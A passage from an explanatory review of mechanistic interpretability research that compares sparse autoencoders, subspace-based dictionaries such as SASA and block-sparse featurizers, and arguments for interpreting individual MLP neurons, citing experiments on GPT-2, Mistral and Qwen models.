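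Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They say the nullspace test would reject even h₃ in the copying network, because they calculate that removing h₃'s nullspace part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. But this calculation leaves the remaining vector shorter than 1. Patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remaining vector to that length brings the output back to 5. The example therefore does not show that the test wrongly rejects h₃. However, the misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled test, because the network has only one output, so the example does show that the test can miss a misleading direction.

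Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to the GPT-2 evidence. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2% of answers, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued in their original paper that several parts of a model often contribute to the same answer, so a direction matters if patching it halves the model's preference for an answer, even if that rarely changes the answer by itself.

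Huang and Hahn argue that their subspaces are less vulnerable, partly because the patching is in the residual stream and partly because they choose subspaces for independence rather than for a large effect. In the copying network, the diagonal and the direction perpendicular to it both vary with x, so each determines the other. A method that minimises dependence would keep h₁ and h₂ separate instead of using this split. More generally, if two subspaces are independent, combining one sentence's value in the first with another sentence's value in the second produces an activation that could plausibly occur. The subspaces found in real models are only approximately independent, so this protection is incomplete.

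## Sparse dictionaries built from subspaces instead of single directions

Huang and Hahn's subspaces must be perpendicular, which limits how many can fit in the activation space. Sparse dictionaries avoid this limit. They can contain many more directions than the space has dimensions, because they use only a few of them for each activation. Dictionaries usually treat each direction as a separate feature, but several methods published in 2026 use small subspaces instead.

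### How a sparse autoencoder works

A standard sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation h as

ĥ = a₁d₁ + … + a_m d_m,

where each d_j is a learned direction of length 1. Each a_j, called a latent, is a number that the encoder computes from h, usually by multiplying h by a matrix, adding a constant and setting negative results to zero. Training minimises

½‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(|a₁| + … + |a_m|).

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes latent activity, so most latents are zero for any given activation. TopK versions drop this penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

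In both versions, a latent records only how strongly its direction is present. That may be enough for a feature such as "this text is in French", but the circle of weekdays needs two coordinates.

### Why a circle takes many directions

Two perpendicular directions can reproduce every point on a circle if their coefficients can be negative, but the penalty on activity is higher for points that need both directions. For a circle of radius 1 and λ = 0.1, the lowest possible loss at the point halfway between the two directions is 0.131. Adding a direction that passes through that point lowers it to 0.095.

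Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature is spread evenly over a sphere, λ is small enough, and every input gets the best possible code, then adding any new direction inside the feature's subspace lowers the average loss, even if the existing directions already span that subspace.

The proof doesn't cover TopK, but a similar problem arises if a feature gets fewer active latents than it has dimensions. If each point on the circle can use only one direction, with either sign, keeping every error below 0.1 takes 16 directions, and keeping every error below 0.01 takes 158. If each point can use two directions, two in total are enough for perfect reconstruction.

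Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle. Each latent covered one arc, and the loss kept falling slightly as latents were added, until there were dozens. A real language model shows a similar pattern. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents that responded to the names of months in an existing autoencoder for Mistral 7B. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the set's activity.

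### When covering a circle crowds out rarer features

A latent used to cover one more arc of a common feature can't be used for a rarer feature. Michaud and colleagues analyse this trade-off by assuming that the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to i^−(1+α), and that a feature given n latents has a loss proportional to n^−β. When β is small, the loss falls slowly, so adding latents to the same feature continues to help for longer.

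If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, N. If β is smaller, it grows only in proportion to

N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, for example, increasing the number of latents tenfold increases the number of features learned only about fivefold. In one simulation with a single curved feature, an autoencoder with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

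It is unclear whether real autoencoders have this problem. When the researchers trained autoencoders on the surfaces of high-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. But when the feature's strength also varied, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each sign. Features in real networks vary in strength, so this is good evidence against the worst case.

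The simple encoder is a likely reason for the difference. A latent switches on when the activation extends far enough along its direction, so a latent that covers a narrow arc for weak activations covers a wide one for strong activations. Dalili and Mahdavi's theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming ideal codes. Dense covering would also produce latents with nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues looked for these in autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B and did not find that they made up a large fraction of the latents.

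### Selecting whole subspaces

The alternative is to build each activation x from a few subspaces:

x = Σ_{g in S} z_g D_g + noise,

where S is the small set of active subspaces, D_g contains the b directions of subspace g, and z_g contains the b coordinates within it. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, and Dalili and Mahdavi both start from this model. The basic method has four steps:

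1. The encoder computes the coordinates z_g for every subspace.
2. It calculates their length, ‖z_g‖.
3. It keeps the k subspaces with the greatest lengths and sets the others to zero.
4. The decoder adds up the contributions of the subspaces that remain, and training reduces the reconstruction error.

Using several coordinates within an active subspace counts as no less sparse than using one. A circle of weekdays can therefore share a single subspace, with each day coded as (cos θ, sin θ). This code has length 1 for every day, so the subspace is active for all of them, and the two coordinates identify the day. Rotating the directions within the subspace doesn't change the length, so the selection step does not depend on the choice of axes.

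Sparsity replaces statistical independence as the constraint between subspaces. The selection rule limits how many subspaces are active at once but allows the active ones to depend on each other. It can even create dependence. If a dictionary has two subspaces and must use exactly one, the second is active whenever the first is inactive.

Fel and colleagues justify the method by assuming that each subspace is active independently of the others with a fixed probability, that the code of an active subspace is uniformly distributed over a ball, and that the noise is Gaussian. Under these assumptions, the most probable code for a known dictionary minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a fixed penalty for each active subspace. This explains why the penalty should apply to whole subspaces, but it does not prove that real activations satisfy the assumptions or that training finds the right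 dictionary.

### Block-sparse featurizers and SASA

Fel and colleagues call their models block-sparse featurizers and test three versions. One learns the encoder and decoder separately, another replaces the fixed number of active subspaces with a penalty on their lengths, and the third, the Grassmannian version, requires the directions within each subspace to be perpendicular. Dalili and Mahdavi call their model a subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, or SASA.

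| | Grassmannian featurizer | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Directions within a subspace | Perpendicular and of length 1 | Length 1, at any angle |
| Encoder | The transposed decoder times one learned number | Learned separately |
| Dimension of a subspace | Fixed in advance | Maximum fixed in advance, with a penalty that can reduce it |
| Main theoretical result | The charge for whole subspaces fits the assumed model | Training can recover the subspace of a single feature |
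| Networks studied | Image models | Language models |

Neither method requires different subspaces to be perpendicular. In SASA's main test, for example, 4,096 six-dimensional subspaces shared an activation space of only 768 dimensions.

SASA's theorem covers a single feature spread evenly over a sphere. If only one subspace can be active at a time, each subspace is large enough, and the penalty on dimension is small enough, every optimal solution assigns almost all of the feature to one subspace and recovers the right directions. The theorem does not cover several features active at once, which is the case dictionaries are meant to handle.

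The penalty on dimension is the nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) of the matrix that maps an activation to a subspace's contribution. In a test with known features, the penalty lowered the average effective dimension of subspaces matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, which is still far above the correct value of 1. Subspaces matched to eight-dimensional features kept an effective dimension of 7.9, so the penalty at least distinguished between the two kinds of feature.

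Fel and colleagues tried several subspace sizes. Reconstruction always improved with larger subspaces, so to choose a size they also counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Specifying which 10 of 1,000 subspaces are active takes about 78 bits, compared with about 239 for 30 of 3,000 separate directions. But larger subspaces need more bits for their coordinates. For DINOv3, an image model, subspaces of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. When the researchers allowed up to 16 dimensions, the average subspace effectively used about three.

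On artificial sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the three versions of the featurizer explained between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape's contribution with a single subspace. A standard sparse autoencoder explained about 53% with a single latent, and an ideal method would have reached 99%.

SASA's main test used activations from GPT-2 Small. The table compares SASA with BatchTopK, a standard autoencoder that applies the TopK limit to a whole batch. Both had 24,576 directions and trained on 300 million tokens.

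| Measure | BatchTopK | SASA |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model performance preserved (higher is better) | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption (lower is better) | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Concept-family absorption (lower is better) | 55.2% | 23.9% |
| Identifying the member of a family (higher is better) | 68.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy of written descriptions (higher is better) | 87.7% | 83.2% |

Absorption happens when a feature's main latent does not respond to an input because a more specific latent does. For example, a latent for months might not respond to "May" because another latent represents only May. The first-letter test checks features such as "starts with S", while the concept families include months, colours and animals. To test identification, Dalili and Mahdavi selected one SASA subspace or up to six ordinary latents for each family, then trained a classifier to tell, for example,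 which month a text mentioned.

SASA's advantages are large, but some of the comparisons are fairer than others. The concept-family test scored whole subspaces for SASA but single latents for the other methods, which may favour SASA. The first-letter test scored single coordinates for every method, so its result is more convincing. When SASA's subspaces had two dimensions instead of six, family absorption rose to 43.4%, close to the best standard method's 46.4%, while first-letter absorption rose only to 13.9%. SASA also reduced the language model's performance about four times as much as BatchTopK did, although both reductions were small.

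Interventions on Mistral 7B suggest that the subspaces affect the model's output. Removing the part of the activation in one month-related subspace lowered the probability that the next token would be a month from 86.1% to 40.9%. Removing control subspaces never lowered it below 84.7%.

Fel and colleagues doubt that block sparsity suits language as well as it suits images. They suspect that language needs dictionaries designed for other structures, such as hierarchies or changes over time. SASA's results show that subspaces can help with language, but not that they are the best choice.

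### Features that still split

In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested the Grassmannian version on a larger artificial problem. They created 64 straight and 64 curved features and summed four of them to make each activation. The featurizer had 256 three-dimensional subspaces and could use four at a time.

Learning the groups of latents during training worked better than finding them afterwards. The featurizer's best-matching subspace explained 77% of a feature's variance on average, compared with 36% for a single latent of a standard autoencoder. Grouping the autoencoder's latents after training raised its figure to 65%. When some features tended to occur together, this grouping reached only 59%, while the featurizer still reached 77%.

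However, some features split between two subspaces even when all features occurred independently. Changing the number of subspaces didn't prevent this, even when there was exactly one per feature. When eight subspaces could be active instead of four, every feature split. In the main experiment, though, each feature stayed whole in at least one of ten training runs.

The two subspaces usually captured nearly perpendicular parts of the same feature. Jerpelea and Ananthram found that both began capturing the feature early in training and then moved apart. Once each captured a different part, removing either one would have raised the error. The researchers say they don't fully understand why this happens.

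The Tournament Top-K rule reduced the problem by making overlapping subspaces compete. It goes through the subspaces from strongest to weakest and skips any that overlaps too much with one it has already accepted. If the overlap grows large enough, the subspace with more wins keeps the feature permanently. On data with correlated features, this raised the share of well-recovered features from 77% to 90%.

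The opposite failure also occurred, with one three-dimensional subspace sometimes representing up to three unrelated straight features, because extra coordinates within an active subspace don't count against sparsity. Penalties on dependence between subspaces also allow unrelated features to share a subspace. Mixing one-, two- and three-dimensional subspaces should have helped, but all four selection rules tested failed. The ordinary rule selected the larger subspaces too often, and correcting for size led to the smaller ones being selected too often.

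### The case for single neurons

Other researchers argue that the hidden neurons of the network's MLPs are already good units. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' axes would normally change what the network computes. For this reason, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) describes the neuron basis as privileged by construction, unlike the axes of the residual stream.

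Earlier evidence favoured dictionaries over individual neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026, first published in 2024) compared 50 random neurons with 50 features from a sparse autoencoder. The neurons were much harder to interpret and typically responded in several unrelated contexts. The usual explanation was superposition, in which unrelated features share neurons.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, an estimated 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. One neuron, for example, responded strongly to the Titanic and weakly to voyages and steam engines in general. Cammarata calls the view a working hypothesis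 and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. As *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) explains, a neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. One neuron in a Llama model responds both to questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and to questions about the author of a Gospel. It promotes the token "John" for both of these seemingly unrelated inputs. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled. This is a percentage of cases rather than neurons, so it isn't a direct check of Cammarata's 90%.

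Other researchers have measured how many neurons matter at a time. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoder features. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, or experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

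*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an explanation of one prediction that lists all the needed neurons would be too long for a person to read.

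### Whether the two kinds of evidence conflict

Most of the evidence about neurons comes from a different part of the network than the evidence about subspaces. The neurons are inside the MLPs, while SASA and the studies of weekday circles examined the residual stream, where the architecture favors individual axes much less. Individual axes can therefore be interpretable in the MLPs even if some features in the residual stream need several dimensions.

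*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* reports that independently trained models develop similar responses along individual axes of the residual stream. It suggests that an axis may inherit these responses from MLP neurons if a few of them provide most of its input. But the axes are only partly privileged, so this similarity doesn't justify treating each one as a separate feature.

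Single directions and subspaces can both correctly describe the same layer. Cammarata described neurons in InceptionV1, an older image model, that each respond to curves at a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found that a single subspace contained curves at every angle, arranged in a continuous loop. Each neuron can be interpreted on its own, but together they represent a feature that needs more than one dimension.

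The two approaches differ in method. If neurons are already readable, researchers can study them directly instead of training a second model that reconstructs activations imperfectly. But a list of curve neurons isn't enough to show that they form a loop, so researchers still need to study groups of neurons.

### Fewer units, harder labels

Using subspaces reduces the number of units a person has to examine. SASA's GPT-2 dictionary groups 24,576 directions into 4,096 subspaces, whereas a standard dictionary treats each direction as a separate latent. A subspace also keeps related values together, so a person can check which month is present without first finding the latents for all the months.

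The drawback is that a short label no longer describes everything a unit does. A latent that responds only to January can be labelled "January", but one of SASA's subspaces responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in a different region. The label "calendar time" leaves out how these regions are arranged. This may be why SASA scored lower on a test in which a language model describes when a unit is active, then uses that description to predict the unit's activity in new texts. The test also measured only how active the subspace was, which leaves out the information in its coordinates.

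The length of a subspace's code shows how strongly the feature is present, and the code's position shows the feature's value. In one experiment, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve objects under a moving artificial sun. The length of one subspace's code followed the scene's brightness for all the objects, so the subspace was easy to label.

The position within a subspace is harder to interpret because the axes are arbitrary. Fel and colleagues choose them with PCA, but these axes need not have recognisable meanings. When they moved through an image generator's subspaces for hats, men and coffee, neighbouring positions gave similar images, but the axes of their grid had no clear meaning. A person may then have to describe the subspace with a map of examples instead of a label for each axis.
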